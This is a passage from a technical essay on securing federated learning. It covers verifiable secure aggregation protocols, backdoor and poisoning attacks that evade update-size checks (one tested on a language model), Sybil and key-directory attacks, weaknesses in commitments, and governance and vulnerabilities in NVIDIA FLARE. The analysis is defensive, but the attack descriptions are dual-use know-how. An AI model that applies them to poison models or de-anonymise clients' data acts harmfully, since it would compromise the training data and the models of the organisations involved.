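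*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) solved that problem by removing invalid updates and continuing without them. Clients hold Shamir shares of one another's updates and check one another's proofs, and the server can correct for a limited number of clients who lie. Like Prio, EIFFeL can enforce any public rule that can be written as arithmetic. With 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, one round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds. But each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, so a round with 1,000 clients would require about 100 times as much work from each.

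*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) made this checking more efficient with a single server. A client needs less than 80 seconds of computing for an update of 250,000 numbers. One version abandons the round if it detects cheating. Another finds and removes the cheating clients, but Ma and colleagues calculate that it typically needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages with the clients, and slow phones can delay each exchange.

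### Armadillo's helpers and their complaints

Armadillo removes cheating clients in three exchanges. It relies on one server and a committee of randomly chosen clients, called decryptors. Ma and colleagues' main configuration uses 512 decryptors.

Each client encrypts its update with a fresh key of 256 numbers. The encryption is additive, so the server can add up the encrypted updates and decrypt the total with the sum of the keys. Only the short keys have to go through secret sharing, however long the updates are.

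1. **Upload.** The client sends the server its encrypted update and an encrypted share of its key for each helper. It also sends commitments and proofs that it encrypted the update correctly, that the shares belong to the key, and that the update is within the limits.
2. **Check.** The server discards clients whose proofs fail and forwards the shares of the rest. Each helper compares its share with the client's commitment and complains if they don't match.
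3. **Sum.** The server tells the helpers which clients remain after valid complaints. Each helper adds up those clients' shares, and the server uses the results to rebuild the sum of the keys.

The complaints are necessary because a client can pass the server's checks and still send one helper a bad share. If that helper left the client out while the others included it, their totals would cover different sets of clients, and the server could not combine them.

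Malicious helpers can make false complaints, so the server needs evidence. Having helpers decrypt and reveal the bad shares as evidence is unsafe, because a malicious client working with the server could copy an honest client's encrypted shares and submit them as its own, with commitments that don't match. The helpers would then complain and reveal the honest client's shares. With 332 of the 512 shares, the attacker could rebuild the key and decrypt the honest client's update.

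Ma and colleagues prevent this by labelling each encrypted share with its sender, its recipient and the aggregation it belongs to. A copy sent under another client's name is therefore invalid, and the helper can report it without revealing its contents.

Even with the labels, a malicious server can forward an honest client's shares under the right name but with altered commitments. The helpers would again detect a mismatch and reveal the shares. Like Bybit's signers, they would use their keys as intended, but based on information an attacker had altered. Armadillo therefore guarantees privacy only against an honest-but-curious server, though that server may collude with malicious clients. RoFL and the first version of ACORN claim privacy against a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues point out that neither includes a formal proof.

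The helpers can also counter the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, in which the server sends one victim the real model and everyone else a model altered to produce zero updates. Clients would send the helpers a fingerprint of the model they received, and the helpers would leave out anyone whose fingerprint differed from the majority's. That would exclude the victim and keep its update secret.

In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds per aggregation, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for the version of ACORN that removes cheating clients. Most of the difference is waiting time. A protocol that tolerates 10% dropouts in total can lose about 3% of clients in each exchange if it has three exchanges, but only 1% if it has ten, so it has to wait longer for slow clients.

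The proofs limit Armadillo to small models. On an Apple M4 chip, a client needed 1.1 seconds of computing for an update of about 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for about 16,000. Each number also had to be a whole number from −6 to 6, so it could record a change in a weight only coarsely. If computing time kept growing in proportion to the size of the update, a client would need about two and a half hours per round for a keyboard model with 10 million weights.

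### Krum on encrypted updates

Kasyap and colleagues wanted servers to run checks beyond a size limit. In PRoVEFL, two or more servers each hold part of a decryption key, and all must cooperate to decrypt. With two servers, each client encrypts its update and sends half to each server. The client also multiplies every number in the update by a secret factor r, which the servers generated together but none of them knows.

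To run Krum, the servers calculate the squared differences between updates under encryption and decrypt only the results. The secret factor multiplies every distance by r², which leaves their ranking unchanged. For a trimmed mean, the servers decrypt the differences between clients' values and use the signs to sort the values. PRoVEFL also supports FLTrust, which requires the servers to have a small clean dataset. The servers train their own update on it and give more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction.

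Each server checks the other's calculations against commitments the clients have published. If a check fails, an honest server refuses to release its part of the decryption and the round stops. This applies the two-key principle to how the servers combine the updates as well as to who can read them.

When the only check was a size limit, PRoVEFL handled the 818,000-weight model in 1.1 seconds with 16 megabytes of traffic. More complex rules need far more communication. With 200 clients and only 100,000 weights, the traffic was 0.5 gigabytes for FLTrust, 5.9 for the trimmed mean and 26 for Krum.

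The servers also learn much more than the final result. Suppose three clients have the values 5, 7 and 9, and the masking factor r is 10. When the servers compute the trimmed mean, they see differences of 20 between neighbours and 40 between the outer two, so they know that the values are evenly spaced. They can do the same for every weight they compare, because r is the same throughout. If clients 1 and 2 collude with a server, they can divide their masked difference of 20 by their real difference of 2 to find r, and then work out that client 3's value is 9.

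Kasyap and colleagues recognise this danger and add a small random number to each masked result. That seems insufficient, because the random numbers must be small enough not to change the clients' order. Dividing a large difference would still give r almost exactly, and an attacker does not need exact values to reconstruct training data.

The published commitments look like a worse problem. In the paper's description, a client commits to each weight u with gᵘ and no random part. Anyone could calculate gᵘ for every possible weight and match the results to the published commitments. If clients round their weights to 16 bits, a table of 65,536 entries would open every commitment in the round. Discrete logarithms are hard to compute only when the attacker cannot try every exponent. Hospitals should not rely on PRoVEFL's privacy unless its commitments include a random part. Adding one would also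 require changes to the servers' checks.

One further leak would remain even with better cryptography, because Krum adopts a single client's update unchanged. Whoever receives the new model can subtract the old one and read that client's update in full.

### Small updates and honest training

A valid size proof shows that an update is small, not that it is harmless. Still, a strict size limit can stop a backdoor that makes a model classify ordinary 7s as 1s, even when an attacker takes part in every round, as Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found and Lycklama and colleagues confirmed.

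Limits were much less effective when the attacker chose rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style. Few honest clients have such examples, so their training does little to undo the backdoor. A stricter limit would also make it harder for the model to learn from honest clients with rare data.

An attacker who knows the limit can also design an update to fit within it. In *OPFL*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered honest updates so that they would pass a chosen check and turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. On a small image network, this worked 90.5% of the time against RoFL's length limit and 89.5% against a similar rule from EIFFeL. On Qwen3, a language model with 600 million parameters, it worked 7% of the time against either. The test applied the attacker's update alone, so a single client would succeed less often in a large round, where its update is averaged with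 many others.

Su and colleagues therefore check whether each client did the training. Before training starts, the client commits to its data and pays a deposit. It then commits to the gradient it computes in each round. A committee picks some of these gradients at random after the client has committed to them, so the client cannot prepare for an audit. For each gradient the committee picks, the client gives the members shares of the training examples, and they repeat the calculation on the shares without seeing the examples.

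The two results never match exactly, because the committee's protocol rounds numbers differently from the client's graphics processor. OPFL measures the usual differences beforehand, in practice steps, and rejects any gradient with a larger one. After 20 practice steps on a language model, the audit wrongly rejected 32% of honest gradients from longer texts, but after 100 it rejected none. The audit also caught every attack that Su and colleagues tried, including ones designed to evade it.

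Repeating all 5,000 training steps for a small image network would take an estimated 1,920 seconds, not counting communication. Auditing 1% of them would take 19.5 seconds, compared with 12,190 seconds for an existing system that proves all the training in zero knowledge.

The low audit rate can still catch clients who cheat often. A client that skips its training in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of getting caught at an audit rate of 1%, and a 99.4% chance at 5%. But one boosted update can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a 1% audit rate would miss it 99 times out of 100. A deposit would deter that attacker only if it were worth about 100 times as much as the backdoor. A size proof on every update would complement the audits by limiting the damage from updates that nobody audits.

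OPFL cannot detect poisoned data, because a client that trains correctly on mislabelled records will pass every audit. The audits also create a new privacy risk. If enough committee members colluded, they could combine their shares and read the client's training examples, which never leave the client in most federated systems.

### Inspecting sums of small groups

A server can avoid most of these proofs by adding up clients' updates in small groups and inspecting each group's sum. If honest clients send updates of about 1 and an attacker sends 100, groups of three have sums of about 3, except for the attacker's group, which has a sum of about 102. The server leaves out that group, so it also loses the updates from the two honest clients in it.

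Colluding attackers could evade this by spreading themselves evenly across the groups, so that every group looked equally abnormal. Zhang and colleagues' protocol therefore assigns clients to new random groups every round, and clients do not know which group they are in. To protect privacy, the protocol shows the server only the leading digits of each group's sum, which are enough to reveal a boosted update.

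This method requires a compromise on group size, because larger groups hide each client better but are more likely to contain a malicious client. The table assumes that 1% of clients are malicious and that each client trains on eight examples.

| Clients per group | Groups with at least one attacker | Examples blended in each sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 40 |
| 10 | 10% | 80 |
| 50 | 39% | 400 |
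| 100 | 63% | 800 |

With ten clients per group, the server would discard about a tenth of the honest updates. Each sum would combine 80 examples, few enough for the best reconstruction attacks to work on simple networks if the server saw the whole sum. Showing the server only the leading digits of each sum makes such attacks harder, but it also hides small malicious shifts like those Baruch and colleagues used against the median. If 10% of clients were malicious, about 65% of the groups would contain an attacker, and the server could not assume that the typical group was honest.

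Grouping is least suitable for hospitals. *SRATTA* (2023) describes an attack on organisations that use secure aggregation. The attack recovers training samples from the combined models alone and works out which samples came from the same client. If ten hospitals were divided into pairs, each hospital's update would be combined with only one other. A hospital that also ran the server could then subtract its own update from its pair's sum to learn about its partner's.

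## Who can change the code, admit clients or release the model

Masks, proofs and split keys work only if clients run the agreed software, the other clients in a round are real, and the finished model goes only to its intended recipients. In many federated systems, one company or administrator controls the software, admits the clients and releases the model, so it can bypass a threshold of any size without breaking the cryptography.

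Changing the software is the most direct way to obtain a client's records. They are unencrypted while the client trains on them, so a few extra lines of code could copy them before the masking starts.

Releasing the model is even easier. In federated averaging, the server holds the finished model. NVIDIA's *Security FAQ* says that FLARE, the company's open-source software for federated learning, saves the model on a disk that the server can access, so whoever administers the server can copy it. FLARE also offers swarm learning, in which a randomly chosen site combines the updates in each round and the final model stays at one of the sites. That site's administrator could then release it. In MOSAIC-FL, any hospital could leak its own decrypted copy.

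### Fake clients

Suppose 100 clients take part in a round of secure aggregation, and the server secretly runs 99 of them as fake (Sybil) clients. The fake clients submit values that add up to 412. The protocol reveals only the total, 421, but the server can subtract 412 to find that the one real client sent 9. It can do this for every weight in the model. If the fake clients all submit zero, the total is the real client's update.

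A threshold doesn't help, because it assumes a limited number of corrupt clients, which was 33 in the earlier example with 100 clients. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) uses fake clients to attack systems in which each client also adds a share of the noise, since the fake clients can leave out their shares. Having an intermediary shuffle the updates doesn't help either, because the server knows what its own 99 clients sent.

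The attack is easy because the server usually chooses who takes part. If an independent lottery picked each round's clients from all registered phones, a server with a million real phones would need about 140 million fake ones for a 50% chance that all 99 of a victim's partners were fake. Kairouz and colleagues add that a malicious server could also fill the group with real phones that an attacker has already taken over.

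Outsiders can also use Sybil clients to poison the model. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) points out that if all clients have equal influence, an attacker who can keep adding clients will eventually outweigh the honest ones. Its defence, FoolsGold, reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble one another. But this requires the server to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Checking clients before they join is compatible with secure aggregation because the server doesn't need to see their updates.

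### Who keeps the directory of keys

Clients in SecAgg rely on a directory of one another's keys. If the server runs the directory alone, it can register any number of fake clients. Gilbert describes an attack in which the server could register 100 fake clients, select 100 real ones, and give each real client only fake partners. The fake clients would have the pairwise masks and the shares of the private masks, so the server could read all 100 real updates in a single round. Signature checks wouldn't detect the attack, because the fake clients have valid keys and sign whatever the server needs.

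Phones can't easily compare what the server sends them because, as Kairouz and colleagues explain, they have no clear way to set up a secure channel independent of the server. In the hospital protocol by Rajabi and Toorani, the server commits to one list of keys, which stops it from swapping keys later but doesn't protect against fake keys that were on the list from the start.

An outside certificate authority puts a second key on admission, because the server cannot add a client until somebody else signs its certificate. OpenFL's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)*, part of the documentation for another open-source framework, describes a simple version:

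1. Alice, who wants to join, creates a key and a certificate request. Her computer displays a hash of the request.
2. She sends the request to Bob, who runs the signing system.
3. Bob phones Alice, and she reads him the hash.
4. Bob enters the hash and signs the certificate.

The call confirms that nobody replaced the request on its way to Bob. It doesn't stop Bob from certifying participants who don't exist, so he should not also run the server. A group of hospitals can add another check by reading the membership list themselves.

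Contacting the owners of a million devices to check each one is impractical. Phones can instead use device attestation, in which hardware in the phone provides evidence that it is genuine. An attacker then needs a real phone for each fake client. At the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed, 99 phones would cost about $2,500, and the attacker could reuse them against one victim after another. Attestation therefore gives little protection against a company that wants to target particular people.

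Attestation helps more if it also covers the software. Kairouz and colleagues suggest that clients with TEEs could prove to one another that they are following the correct protocol. Someone who owned 99 of these phones could still choose the phones' data and predict their updates, but could not make them leave out their share of the noise. But *Confidential Federated Computations* notes that TEEs are not widely available on client devices.

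### Insiders with different jobs

The same paper describes two rules for the people who run a federated system. Multi-party authorization means that nobody can access a protected resource alone, so an attacker needs several insiders to collude. Separation of duties requires that these people's roles don't overlap. For example, the data scientist who writes an analysis should not also operate the data centre.

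These rules help more when fewer people can fill each role. Suppose a company has 50 engineers, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of an account. If any one of them can change the software alone, the chance that an attacker gains that power within a year is 39%. Requiring any two engineers to agree lowers it to 9%, which is still high because 50 people form 1,225 possible pairs. If 25 engineers can only write changes and the other 25 can only approve them, the chance is 5%. With five people in each role, it is 0.24%.

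*Confidential Federated Computations* considers what a person in each role could do:

| Role | Harm that one person could attempt | Obstacle in Google's design |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Write an analysis with too little noise, or repeat one until the noise averages out | The key service refuses to release the data |
| Policy author | Write rules that allow harmful analyses | Outsiders can read the policy |
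| Software author | Write code that exposes individual records | Outsiders can read the code |
| Platform operator | Run an analysis with and without one person's data, then subtract | The key service limits how often programs can use the data |
| Data centre operator | Read or alter stored data | Encryption, though the design excludes physical attacks on the TEEs |

The policy and software authors are the weak point, because the technical design makes their actions visible but does not prevent them. Internal approval rules can restrain them, but the approvers may all work for the same company, so one instruction from management or one court order could get people in every role to cooperate. If phones required a signature from an outside auditor, management would find it harder to control every approval, although a court could still compel both organisations.

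### What a hospital can refuse in NVIDIA FLARE

FLARE has a permission system designed for separate organisations. NVIDIA's *Terminologies and Roles* describes four roles. A single project administrator manages the server and approves users and sites. Each organisation has an administrator for its sites. Lead researchers run studies, and member researchers help prepare their sites.

Until version 2.2.1, the server enforced one set of permissions for everybody, but each site now enforces its own, according to NVIDIA's *Identity Security*. When a researcher submits a training job, only the server checks whether they may. When the server later schedules the job, every site involved checks again under its own policy. If the job includes custom code, each site also checks whether it accepts such code from that researcher.

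In NVIDIA FLARE, a hospital can accept standard jobs from any partner but custom code only from its own staff, and it can disable remote commands on its machines. According to NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management*, the hospital can also set privacy filters, such as one that adds noise, which apply to every result before it leaves the site. Hospitals can't rely on researchers to choose these filters, because strong privacy may not be in the researchers' interest. But if a hospital never writes a privacy policy, FLARE applies no site-level privacy controls.

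The hospital's control ends once its results reach the server. Commands to download or delete a job run only on the server, and a site's rules for those commands have no effect. A hospital can refuse to help train a model, but once it has helped, it can't use FLARE to veto the model's release.

NVIDIA states that "no central authority can override a local site's security decisions". FLARE does apply the rules this way, but a site's own policy can give the project administrator a great deal of power over it. The sample policy in the documentation grants this person every right, with the comment "can do everything on my site". A hospital that copied this policy would let one outsider run custom code on its records.

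Deleting that line would not fully solve the problem. Sites recognise users by certificates, signed by the project administrator, that give their name, organisation and role. A dishonest administrator could presumably certify an invented lead researcher at the hospital. The hospital's policy would then treat the impostor's custom code as coming from its own staff. FLARE lets sites add their own login checks, which would prevent this if the administrator had no control over them.

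In the standard setup, the administrator's software also generates every participant's private key. NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* describes a newer workflow that lets participants create and keep their own keys, although the administrator still signs every admission. Participants can confirm that they have the right root certificate by comparing its fingerprint through a separate channel, but the software lets them skip this step. The workflow doesn't directly support homomorphic encryption or TEEs, which need matching settings at every site. NVIDIA directs projects that use them to the standard setup, so participants may have to give the administrator more control over their keys to get these protections.

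Requiring separate accounts does not guarantee that different people hold them. OHSU Knight Cancer Institute's *NVFlare in Cancer Research* describes a pilot in which each institution needs one account to manage its machines and another to submit jobs. The accounts need different email addresses, but one person with two addresses could hold both.

### Flaws that bypass the permissions

On 28 April 2026 NVIDIA disclosed three vulnerabilities in FLARE. An attacker could use two of them to run code on other participants' machines or on the server, regardless of the permissions in place.

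One flaw is in FOBS, the format FLARE uses to encode messages, which NVIDIA lists among FLARE's security features. The receiving program rebuilds objects from each message, and a malicious message can make it run the attacker's code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. The attacker needs network access and only low privileges. A stolen account at one hospital might be enough to take over the server, and from there the attacker could probably send malicious messages to the other hospitals.

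The second flaw threatens the admission process because it is in the Dashboard, the website where the project administrator approves users and sites and where participants download their credentials. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) rates it 9.8 because an attacker doesn't need an account. An outsider could alter an identifier in a request to bypass the permission checks, gain higher privileges and possibly run code. The third flaw, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026), lets a remote user read any file on the system.

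The first two flaws affect every version before 2.7.2, and Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) reports that 2.7.2 fixes all three. A day after the disclosure, CISA recorded no known exploitation of the FOBS or Dashboard flaws. Sites that all run the same old version still risk failing together because of a shared flaw.

### Noticing a changed program

Google's reproducible builds and public log let outsiders notice when someone changes a program. The changed program's hash appears in the log, and anyone can build the published source code to check whether it gives the same hash.

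*Confidential Federated Computations* explains why the log is necessary. In an earlier version of Google's system, each phone kept a record of the programs it had accepted. An auditor might have had to inspect every phone to be sure none had accepted a different program. With the log, the auditor only has to watch for new entries signed with Google's key.

Readers of the log may still notice a harmful program too late. Google's new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, or nearly three million a day. If somebody published a program that released raw records and a reader raised the alarm three days later, phones could already have sent almost nine million uploads under the harmful policy. The alarm would not undo the operator's access to records it had already read. It also depends on someone checking new entries promptly and understanding the code.

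The paper describes access logs in general as "a reactive method designed to act as a deterrent". They may deter a company that cares about its reputation, but are much less likely to deter an intruder with a stolen signing key. Phones could prevent more attacks by requiring an independent auditor's signature, or by refusing any program that has been in the log for less than a week.

Neither step would protect against changes to the phone's own software, which reads the data before encrypting it. Google publishes its part of that code, but the apps that contain it may be proprietary or built in ways that outsiders can't reproduce. Whoever ships the app still needs no one else's approval to access everything the app can read.

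### What approvals cost

Extra approvals take time. In FLARE, the server can accept a job that the sites later reject. FLARE doesn't check with the sites at submission, partly because some may be offline. Suppose ten hospitals each have an independent 90% chance of approving a legitimate job within a day. The chance that all ten approve it in that time is only 35%, but the chance that at least eight do is 93%. A group can avoid most of the delay by letting a job start once eight hospitals have approved it, as long as the absent hospitals' data isn't essential.

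A compulsory one-week wait can also be dangerous, because it holds back urgent security fixes as well as harmful programs. Organisations therefore tend to want emergency access that lets one person act alone, but an attacker who gains that access doesn't need a second person's approval either. Staff may also start using it for ordinary work because it is faster. Emergency permissions should expire within hours, their use should alert the other organisations, and someone else should review each use. If staff need them every week, the ordinary approval process is too slow.

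The opposite problem is that reviewers may approve a change without checking it. If one reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting a hidden flaw, two working independently have a 75% chance. If the second signs because the first already has, the chance stays at 50%. Bybit's requirement for three signatures failed because the signers did not check what they were approving. An organisation can test its reviewers by occasionally submitting a harmless change that they should reject and counting how many approve it.
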